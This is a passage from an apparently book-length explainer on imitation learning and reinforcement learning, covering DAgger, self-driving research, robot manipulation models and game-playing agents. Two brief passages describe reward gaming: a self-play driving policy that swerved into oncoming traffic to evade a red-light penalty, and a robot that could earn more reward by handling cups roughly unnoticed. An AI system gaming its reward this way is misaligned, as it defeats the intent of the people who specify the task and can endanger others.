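Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with average probability e per step in the situations the demonstrator met, and a run lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, as with labelling photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be eT. But a mistake can take the car into a situation the demonstrator never met, where the training data don't show what to do and the error rate may be much higher than e. In the worst case, the policy makes a mistake at every later step too.

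The chance that the policy has left the demonstrator's path by any given step is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step, which is eT. If each of the T steps can cost at most 1, then

extra cost ≤ T × eT = eT²

This is the result of Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Some problems do reach the limit. Since e is an average, all the risk can fall on the first step, where a mistake has probability eT and ruins the whole run. If the risk is the same at every step, the cost is about half as large for short runs. With e = 0.001, the numbers are:

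| Steps (T) | Chance of no mistake | Expected wrong steps if the car always recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 368 |

A policy that makes ten decisions per second makes 1,000 of them in 100 seconds of driving. If it agrees with the driver 99.9% of the time, it has a 37% chance of getting through those 100 seconds without a mistake. How much a mistake matters depends almost entirely on whether the policy can recover from it.

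### Corrections from the demonstrator

One remedy is to let the learner drive and ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations it gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes one version, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. That policy then drives, and the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken at each step. Those actions are added to the original data, a new policy is trained on the combined data, and the cycle repeats.

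For a policy with error rate e in the situations it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

extra cost ≤ u × eT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. A driver needs only a few steps to re-centre a car that is 20 centimetres off, so u is small in that case. If u is 3, the bound for the 1,000-step run is 3, compared with 1,000 under the earlier formula. But if one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u may be close to T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

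Bagnell compares behavioral cloning with DAgger in a racing video game. The cloned policy failed three or four times per lap, however much data it had. With the same number of examples from the teacher, DAgger quickly got close to zero failures per lap.

DAgger is still imitation learning, since every training target is an action chosen by a person, but it changes which situations the person responds to. It also needs a demonstrator available throughout training and a safe place for a half-trained policy to make mistakes, which is harder to arrange on a public road than in a game.

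### When plain cloning is enough

The eT² bound made cloning look unsuitable for long tasks, but Foster and colleagues showed that this is often too pessimistic. Their argument counts whole recorded runs instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction δ of runs. The chance that it agrees with all n recorded runs is

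(1 − δ)ⁿ

however long the runs are. The policy in the last row of the table departs from the expert in 63% of runs, so it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of matching ten of them. Longer runs make a mistake more costly, but they also make a bad policy easier to detect.

Training selects from many candidate policies, so it needs more data than this example suggests. If there are N candidates and a run can earn at most R in reward, the shortfall from cloning with the logarithmic loss is at most on the order of R × log N / n. This bound depends on T only if R does. If the car earns reward at every step, R grows with T, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this bound without further assumptions.

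The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly, and the improvement from T² to T relies on using the same policy at every step. If the expert's choices vary, the T² scaling can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Human drivers don't fit these conditions very well, because their choices vary and they notice things that a car's sensors may miss. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't reproduce the expert everywhere, and argues that they need to interact with the environment as well as study demonstrations.

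Steering creates another difficulty because an angle is a continuous quantity, so a model will almost never choose exactly the same angle as a driver, although it can choose exactly the same word as a writer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a simple, smooth policy can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances would die out if the policy did nothing. The demonstrations may not show which of two possible systems the policy is controlling, and a correction that steadies one can destabilise the other. For example, an error of one millimetre that grows by 1% per step is under three millimetres after 100 steps but about 21 metres after 1,000.

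The proof uses specially constructed problems, so it shows what can happen rather than what a typical car will do. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways to avoid the exponential growth in error. A policy can commit to several actions at a time, or generate them with a more complex, randomised method. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations cover enough different situations, which is roughly what Pomerleau's shifted images provided. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in every case.

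### Adding a penalty for crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tested the practical limits of imitation in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method maximises a sum of two terms:

expected reward + λ × log-probability of the recorded drivers' actions

The reward is zero or negative, and it penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The number λ sets the weight of imitation. The recorded driving provides plenty of guidance in common situations, but in rare ones the policy has to rely mainly on the reward.

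Lu and colleagues compared this method with plain cloning, RL alone, and an adversarial method that imitates drivers while practising in simulation. They also trained a model to rate how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss. The results below are for policies trained on the tenth of segments rated most dangerous. A failure is a test segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route relative to the distance the recorded driver covered.

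| Method | Failures, most dangerous 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the most dangerous segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method and 55% less often than plain cloning. Over all segments, imitation with practice did slightly better, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less distance, which may have helped it avoid failures. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress largely fixed the shortfall in distance without making the policy much less safe.

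They also examined 40 failures from each of these two methods. Seven of the combined policy's failures involved straying into another lane or merging badly, compared with none for the better imitation policy. The reward didn't include traffic rules, so the policy could learn them only from the drivers. In 15 other failures, another vehicle hit the combined policy's car because that car was no longer where the recorded driver had been. The other vehicles were replaying their original movements and couldn't react, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real road.

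### Training a commercial system

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that imitation is still the dominant approach in driving research, and that systems combining it with RL usually still learn mainly from human driving.

Waymo's own system has moved further from that pattern. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that Waymo adapts into three: a driver, a simulator and a critic that judges driving. Part of this model comes from Google's Gemini, which Waymo fine-tuned on driving. The full-sized versions are too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones. Waymo then trains the driver by RL in the simulator. On the road, a separate validation layer checks the paths that the driver model proposes.

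Waymo also trains its system on records of driverless trips. The critic flags poor driving in them, and Waymo generates better alternatives for training. This resembles DAgger because the corrections cover situations that resulted from the car's own driving. But Waymo doesn't say that people write the corrections, and if a model does, the system is no longer learning from a record of human behavior at this stage. Waymo says it once relied heavily on manual driving data and now has far more driverless miles than manual ones. It doesn't say how much each source contributes to training, so human driving could still account for much of what the system learned first.

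Simulation also lets developers test situations they have never recorded. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. The simulator generates camera and lidar data for events the fleet has never encountered. Nobody has demonstrated how to drive through these events, so training on them has to use a reward, a critic's judgement or a correction made afterwards.

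Waymo's results are hard to explain if its cars only copy the average driver. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports more than 170 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, depending on the severity of crash counted. This doesn't show that RL caused the improvement. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a good copy of a careful driver, with sensors facing every direction, might also have fewer crashes than the average human driver.

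Other companies are still collecting recorded driving. TTNews reports that the chip maker Nvidia has partnered with Uber to collect millions of hours of robotaxi driving data for training driverless models.

### Driving learned without human drivers

Self-play, a method best known from board games, trains a policy by having it interact with copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applies it to driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, fills a map with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network. Each road user receives rewards for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The weights on these rewards vary, so some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. One training run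 covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The policy never trained on human driving, but it beat the best previous specialised systems on three standard tests. Two of these use scenarios from recorded traffic, and on one of those two it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of the collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In longer simulations, it averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents, although the surrounding traffic consisted of copies of itself set to drive safely. All of these tests were in simulation, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly rather than from camera images.

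The system trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also drove in a fairly human-like way. It scored 0.62 on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, ahead of several systems trained to predict human driving. But people had still used the reward to tell it a good deal about how to drive. A penalty for running a red light, for example, conveys a human convention without a demonstration. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it.

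In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and found that small differences in such rewards can matter a great deal. On one set of test routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. They used much smaller networks and far less simulated driving, so this wasn't an exact replication. One policy had learned to get around red lights by swerving into the oncoming lane, because the line that triggered the penalty covered only its own lane. These swerves accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others occurred because the training and the test defined a violation differently.

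The policies also tended to stop at stop signs only when another vehicle was coming. Self-play had taught them to stop for other traffic, but not that drivers must stop even when the road is clear. Sisask and colleagues had deliberately left out a penalty for driving past the signs, since most of the stop lines on their map belonged to yield signs. Of the stop-sign violations they watched, 62% happened when there was nobody to give way to, and 14% created a dangerous situation.

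More practice with copies of itself doesn't necessarily prepare a policy for other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies for 100 billion steps and found that scale alone didn't close the performance gap between driving among copies and driving among cars that run a different program. It suggests training with a mixture of driving styles, as Gigaflow does. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human demonstrations and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. *SPACeR* (2025) adds imitation to self-play by using a model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour.

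Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving this takes. They first cloned a small amount of it to make a fixed reference policy, which they call an anchor. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, plus a KL penalty for differing from the anchor. The penalty works like the one in InstructGPT's training. They tested the policies among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving:

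| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and another 29 hours made no clear difference. But the policy trained with human data left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests compared with 0.6% for the policy trained without it. Self-play without this data still used some information about where people drive, because its starting positions and destinations came from recorded traffic.

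The 30 minutes of human driving is about a millionth of the 63 years of simulated driving in the same training run. It can still have a large effect because the penalty applies in every situation the policy reaches, including many that the 30 minutes didn't cover. In those situations, the penalty pulls the policy towards a small network's prediction of what a person would do, and that prediction may be wrong.

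## Robots taught by demonstration

Robot arms that fold laundry or pack boxes still learn mainly by copying people. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) call behavioural cloning from large sets of demonstrations the dominant way to train general-purpose robots that handle objects. This is imitation in the narrow sense, since every movement changes what the robot sees next. Walking robots, by contrast, mostly learn by RL in simulation.

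### Recording a demonstration

At Encord, a San Francisco startup, Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making mechanical arms pour the same cup of coffee. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes how he controls them remotely through sensors on his hands and arms. After each pour he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot and starts again, hundreds of times. Encord charges robot developers up to $1,000 for an hour of the data.

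*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical robot from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models. It has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper. One camera sits between the arms and another on each wrist. The arms receive new target positions 50 times a second, as a set of 14 numbers, one for each joint and gripper. A demonstration is therefore a long list of pairs, each containing what the cameras and joint sensors showed and the 14 numbers that the operator's movements produced next.

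The network that learns from these pairs has usually already been trained on pictures and text, much of it from the web. Developers call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Physical Intelligence starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, and adds a smaller network that produces the movements. The model can therefore recognise an espresso machine before anyone shows it how to use one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses the usual cloning objective, except that the model predicts a short sequence of movements instead of a single action. The model bases this prediction on what the robot senses and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".

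### Why the model predicts a second at a time

Physical Intelligence's model outputs 50 actions at once, which is one second of movement. The robot typically carries out only the first 20 or so before the model receives new camera images. Xu and colleagues' test tasks, such as plugging in a cable, last 30 to 120 seconds, or 1,500 to 6,000 steps. At 20 steps per decision, the model makes only 75 to 300 decisions, so it has fewer chances to make the compounding errors that affect driving models trained by behavioral cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions is one remedy for exponential error growth. It is also practical, because a model with billions of parameters is too slow to run 50 times a second.

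The drawback is that the robot doesn't react to new pictures while it carries out a sequence. If a cup starts to slip just after the model receives a picture, the robot continues as planned for up to 0.4 seconds.

### Two good routes and a bad average

People often do the same task in different ways. Suppose a mug stands directly between a gripper and the plate it has to reach. In half of the demonstrations the operator passes 10 cm to the left of the mug, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. A model that predicts one position and trains on squared error would have these losses:

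| Predicted position | Loss when the operator went left | Loss when the operator went right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm left | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Straight ahead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 cm right | 400 | 0 | 200 |

Suppose some operators steer the gripper left around a mug and others steer it right. Training that minimizes the average squared error teaches the robot the average of the two routes, so the gripper hits the mug, which no operator did. Collecting more demonstrations wouldn't help, because the average would stay the same.

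The model has to represent both routes and then choose one. Some robot models do this by turning movements into tokens and giving each token a probability, as a language model does with words. Many recent ones use flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it into an action in a few steps. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated action a with noise ε,

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action). The network sees x, τ and the camera images, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action.

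In the mug example, positive numbers are to the right, the noise is typically about 1 cm in size, and the network takes five steps, as in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. If the noise is 0.5 cm, a perfectly trained network moves it to 0.4, 2.4, 4.9, 7.5 and then 10 cm, so the gripper passes on the right. If the noise is −0.5 cm, it ends at −10 cm and the gripper passes on the left. The first step goes slightly towards the mug because the network is still averaging the two routes. After that, the position is far enough to one side that a demonstration of the other route is an unlikely explanation for it. Because the model predicts a whole sequence, it also chooses one route for the next second of movement, rather than choosing left and then, a fiftieth of a second later, right.

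Larger datasets make this problem worse, since they mix careful and careless operators, different robots and failed attempts. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that a model trained on such a mixture without further information averages the strategies and performs poorly. They label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The model learns what good and bad work look like, and the user then asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

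### Hours of human data

The companies that train these models have greatly increased the amount of human data they use, mainly by recording people without a robot. Several of the figures below come from the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the rest come from the developers or, for GR00T 2, from a news report.

| Model | Main human data | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | Remotely controlled robots | About 10,000 |
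| LingBot-VLA | Remotely controlled robots | About 20,000 |
| π∗0.6 (Physical Intelligence) | Remotely controlled robots | "Tens of thousands" |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hand-held grippers | Over 100,000 |
| GEN-0 (Generalist) | Wearable devices | 270,000 |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | Wearable devices | Over 500,000 |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | Video from people's point of view | 20,000 |
| GR00T 2 (Nvidia) | Video from people's point of view | Over 400,000 |

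Half a million hours is 57 years of continuous activity, but that is still far less human behaviour than language-model developers have to copy.

Cost explains much of the move away from remote control. At Encord's top price, half a million hours would cost $500 million. Generalist, a robotics company, says remote control also produces slow, awkward demonstrations because operators can't feel what the robot touches, see it clearly or control the robot without a delay. Generalist instead uses wearable pincers. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, these record small hand movements and video while people do manual work. The general training for GEN-0 and GEN-1 uses no robot data.

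Ordinary video is cheaper still. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that a Chinese clothing factory pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera on their heads. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of such video in two years, with the help of up to 600,000 people. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film their housework and has received 37.5 million clips. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes a similar company, Micro1, whose roughly 4,000 contractors send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. The founder of another data company told Yang that only about half of the footage it receives is usable.

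Video also leaves out part of what a robot has to copy. A film of someone tightening a jar lid doesn't show how hard they grip or twist, and a human hand has more fingers and joints than a gripper. Developers can estimate hand movements from the video and train the robot on those, or they can use the video less directly. For π0.7, video helps train a separate model that generates an image of how the scene should look after the next step, which the robot then tries to match. Both methods use data from people, but only the estimated movements show how to move an arm, and they do so imperfectly.

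### What more data buys

An early study of robot training data found that variety mattered more than quantity. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a policy's performance with new objects and in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of objects and places in its training data. In a power law, each doubling of one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor. With the objects and places held fixed, there was no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. Each fit used only six data points.

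Later experiments are far larger. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), the report on LingBot-VLA, found that success rates kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the error in predicting the demonstrator's next action fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, stopped improving early, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than volume, which agrees with the earlier result.

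Xiaomi tested how far such gains carry over to real robots. It trained models on different amounts of data from hand-held grippers, gave each model the same further training on robots, and tried them on four tasks, including packing a bag and tidying a sofa, in places they had not seen.

| Hours of gripper data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 | 53% |
| About 10,000 | 69% |
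| About 20,000 | 75% |

The failure rate fell from 47% to 31% to 25% in the last three rows, so each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If this trend continued, JD's planned 10 million hours would bring failures down to about 4%, and reaching 1% would take more than half a billion hours. This is a crude extrapolation from three points, and a larger model would need less data, since Xiaomi's largest succeeded 79% of the time with the same 20,000 hours. Still, it suggests that collecting more demonstrations is a slow way to make a robot reliable. A Micro1 executive told Yang that robots will probably need billions of hours of demonstrations, although his company sells that data.

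Training on the specific job improves performance much more quickly. Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, after about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-0 averaged 64% on these tasks, and a model without the general training averaged 19%. GEN-1 also used RL and several other new methods, so its larger dataset doesn't account for the whole improvement over GEN-0.

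The newest models can sometimes copy a task without retraining. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that attempts a new task after a single example. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports that, across ten simple tasks, the model succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. The demonstration works like an example in a language model's prompt. It still shows the robot what to do, but the robot's ability to use it comes from earlier training.

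### Practice after demonstration

According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), it usually isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time with imitation alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time at a useful speed. To address this, the company uses a method called Recap, which adds corrections and practice to the original demonstrations.

The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong. As in DAgger, these corrections show what to do in situations created by the robot's own mistakes. Amin and colleagues found the corrections useful for large mistakes but not for fine details such as speed, partly because taking over disrupts the task.

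For those details, the robot learns from the results of its own attempts. The reward is −1 for every step, plus a large penalty for failure, so the best attempt is a fast success. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps remaining. Recap then rates each stretch of movement by its advantage:

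advantage = reward during the stretch + value after it − value before it

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts 1,000 more steps. The robot spends 50 steps picking up the metal filter holder. If it gets a good grip and the prediction falls to 900 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. If it picks up the holder at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. The bad grip gets a low rating even though the failure comes later, when the holder won't fit into the machine.

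Recap trains the model to predict all the movements, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to the input. It always labels corrections positive. In use, the input includes "Advantage: positive", and the model produces the kind of movement that led to good results. The training loss is essentially the one used for cloning, but many of the movements are the robot's own, and their results determine which ones it repeats.

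Recap more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. These figures combine the effects of corrections and practice, but Amin and colleagues also tested practice without corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts increased completions per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

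Xu and colleagues' later method is faster because it practises only the hardest part of a task. It leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the model's proposed movements, with a penalty for moving too far from them. InstructGPT and Cornelisse and colleagues' driving experiments use similar penalties. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried, because the small network then had to search through all possible movements. With the penalty, the method needed between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. Success at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times faster. *eRLT* (2026), which builds on this work, used 80 to 90 attempts for each of two cable-insertion tasks.

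Practice can also take a robot beyond what its demonstrators did. In half of its attempts to plug in a network cable, the trained robot was faster than every human demonstration. If the plug didn't go in at first, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which none of the demonstrators had done. A version of DAgger trained on the human corrections succeeded about as often but was much slower, because it was limited to the speed of human movements.

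In this case the new behaviour was helpful, but Generalist warns that improvisation can be a liability, because a robot's success also depends on avoiding what it should not do. Recap's reward includes only time and a person's verdict. If a robot gets faster by handling cups roughly and the person doesn't notice, it will receive a higher reward. A demonstrator would probably have been gentle without being told, but each round of practice reduces the influence of that example.

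Robot developers have also begun training models to imitate specialists that learned through practice, as DeepSeek does with its language models. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes training one general model on recordings from the robots that had practised with Recap. The general model matched those specialists' success rates on tasks involving laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster.

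### Why walking is different

A walking robot can learn without a demonstrator. Developers typically build a simulated copy of the robot, let it move its joints almost at random, and reward it for travelling at the requested speed without falling or wasting energy. They also vary the simulated weight, friction and terrain, so that conditions on the real robot resemble those it trained on. Ai, Dai and colleagues varied the body as well, training a single policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots without further training.

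Developers sometimes still use human demonstrations to set the style of a robot's movement. To make a humanoid move naturally, a developer can record a person walking or dancing and reward the robot for keeping its pose close to the person's at each moment. The robot is still imitating the person, but it learns to do so through a reward. The recording shows what the movement should look like, but the robot has to learn by trial and error which motor commands produce it without a fall, because its weight and joints differ from the person's.

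The same approach works less well for hands, partly because trials on real robots take so much time and work. A simulated fall damages nothing, and a computer can run thousands of simulations at once. A million one-minute attempts on a real robot would take almost two years, not counting repairs or the time to put everything back in place. Recap and the method from Xu and colleagues can work with hundreds of attempts because demonstrations have already taught the robot most of the task.

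Developers could avoid that cost if simulators were good enough, but handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. Walking mostly involves stiff parts pressing on the ground, whereas folding a shirt or making coffee involves cloth, liquid, cardboard and many small contacts. A slight error in simulated friction can decide whether a grip holds. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two Physical Intelligence researchers argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the physical world. Their company depends on real data, so they aren't neutral, but current practice is consistent with their view.

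Rewards are also harder to write for tasks done with the hands than for walking. A simulator can measure a walking robot's speed and whether it has fallen at every step, so even clumsy first attempts get slightly different scores. No simple formula measures whether a shirt is neatly folded, so Amin and colleagues had people judge the results. An untrained robot also can't learn from a judgment made only at the end, because random arm movements will practically never fold a shirt. As with language models, imitation has to come first so that some attempts succeed.

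A robot can combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning (RL). NaVILA, a navigation system covered in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, uses a vision-language model to choose movement commands in words and a separate policy trained by RL to carry them out. A humanoid built this way could learn household work from human demonstrations and learn to balance almost entirely through RL.

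## Game playing and computer use

Christiano counted games as an exception to his claim because a game's rules already supply an objective. The exception has become stronger for board games since 2016. But imitation has returned in video games, and most agents also first learn to operate a computer by imitation.

### AlphaGo, with and without human games

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was first trained to imitate human players. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training a network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. On games it hadn't seen, the network predicted the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier systems.

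A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Another network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position, and a search program used the networks to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

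The finished program still used the network trained by imitation to suggest moves for the search. The network trained by self-play was the better player but worked less well in this role. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human choices cover several promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, used no human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professional players' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

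AlphaGo Zero does use something close to the cloning loss. In each position, the program searches ahead and arrives at a probability π for each move. The network, which gives the moves probabilities p and predicts the result as v, then trains on

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result of the game. (The full version adds a small penalty for large weights.) The second term trains the network to copy the search. The search plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead, and a better network makes the next search better still. So AlphaGo Zero has an expert to imitate, but the expert is its own search, and the only outside standard is who won.

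### Video games and the missing button presses

Self-play suits Go because the rules decide the winner and a computer can easily play millions of games. Most video games are harder to train on. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) notes that RL has produced superhuman players of StarCraft II and Dota 2, but that these agents each play only one game, cost a lot to train and need special simulators that most games don't have.

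People have posted a vast amount of recorded gameplay online. The videos show what happened on the screen but usually not which buttons the player pressed, so they record the situations players faced without the actions they took.

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to learn from online videos of the building game Minecraft, which don't record the players' key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. It used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's action from the video before and after it. This is much easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the result. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and OpenAI then trained a second network on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

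The cloned network could gather wood and make simple tools. OpenAI then trained it with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. The trained agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. An agent trained with RL but without the cloning stage earned almost no reward. A KL penalty kept the agent's behavior close to the cloned network's during RL, much as in InstructGPT.

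NitroGen, from Nvidia and several universities, extends the idea to more than 1,000 games. Some gameplay videos show a picture of the player's controller in a corner, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such video from 818 people and trained a network to identify the pressed buttons, which it did correctly in 96% of frames. They then covered up the controller so that NitroGen couldn't see the buttons. They also discarded stretches in which the player did little, because a model trained on them did nothing too often. This left about 40,000 hours.

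NitroGen learned from these by cloning alone, without rewards. It takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions, using flow matching as many robot models do. It could complete some tasks in many kinds of games, including ones with randomly generated levels that it can't have memorised. It played none of them nearly as well as AlphaGo Zero plays Go. Magne and colleagues also left a game out of the training data and then fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of play from it. NitroGen completed about 10% more tasks on average than a new network trained on the same play, which means a success rate of 40% would rise to 44%. The largest relative gain was 52%, for one type of task with only 30 hours of data.

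### Playing like a person of a given strength

Sometimes the goal is for a program to act like a person. A beginner learns little from losing to an unbeatable chess program, and may prefer an opponent who makes a beginner's mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from players at one rating level, ranging from 1100 to 1900 (higher ratings mean stronger players).

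Maia's best accuracy was just over 52%. Its worst was 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. No conventional chess program exceeded 46% at any level. A player has more than 30 legal moves on average (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2024), so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Even a perfect imitator would fall well short of 100%, because two players of equal strength often choose different moves. Searching through future moves, which had made AlphaGo so strong, made Maia's predictions worse.

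*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games containing 9.1 billion positions. Its input includes both players' ratings, grouped into 11 bands according to *Playing Dumb* (2026), so a user can ask what a weaker or stronger player would do in the same position. A May 2026 paper describes Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Matilda* also mentions a similar network for Go that accounts for a player's strength and era.

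Copying an individual takes more work. *Matilda* reports that fine-tuning the original Maia on one person's games improved its accuracy by four or five percentage points, but required at least 5,000 games. A later method needs only about 20 games. Maia's resemblance to human players is also incomplete. *Modeling the Centaur* found that Maia shares the human preference for captures and checks, but not the reluctance to move pieces backwards that earlier research had found in people.

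### How an imitator can beat everyone it copies

An imitator can also play better than its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The records gave only the moves and the final result, without a board or the rules. The three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did no better than the best players in its training data.

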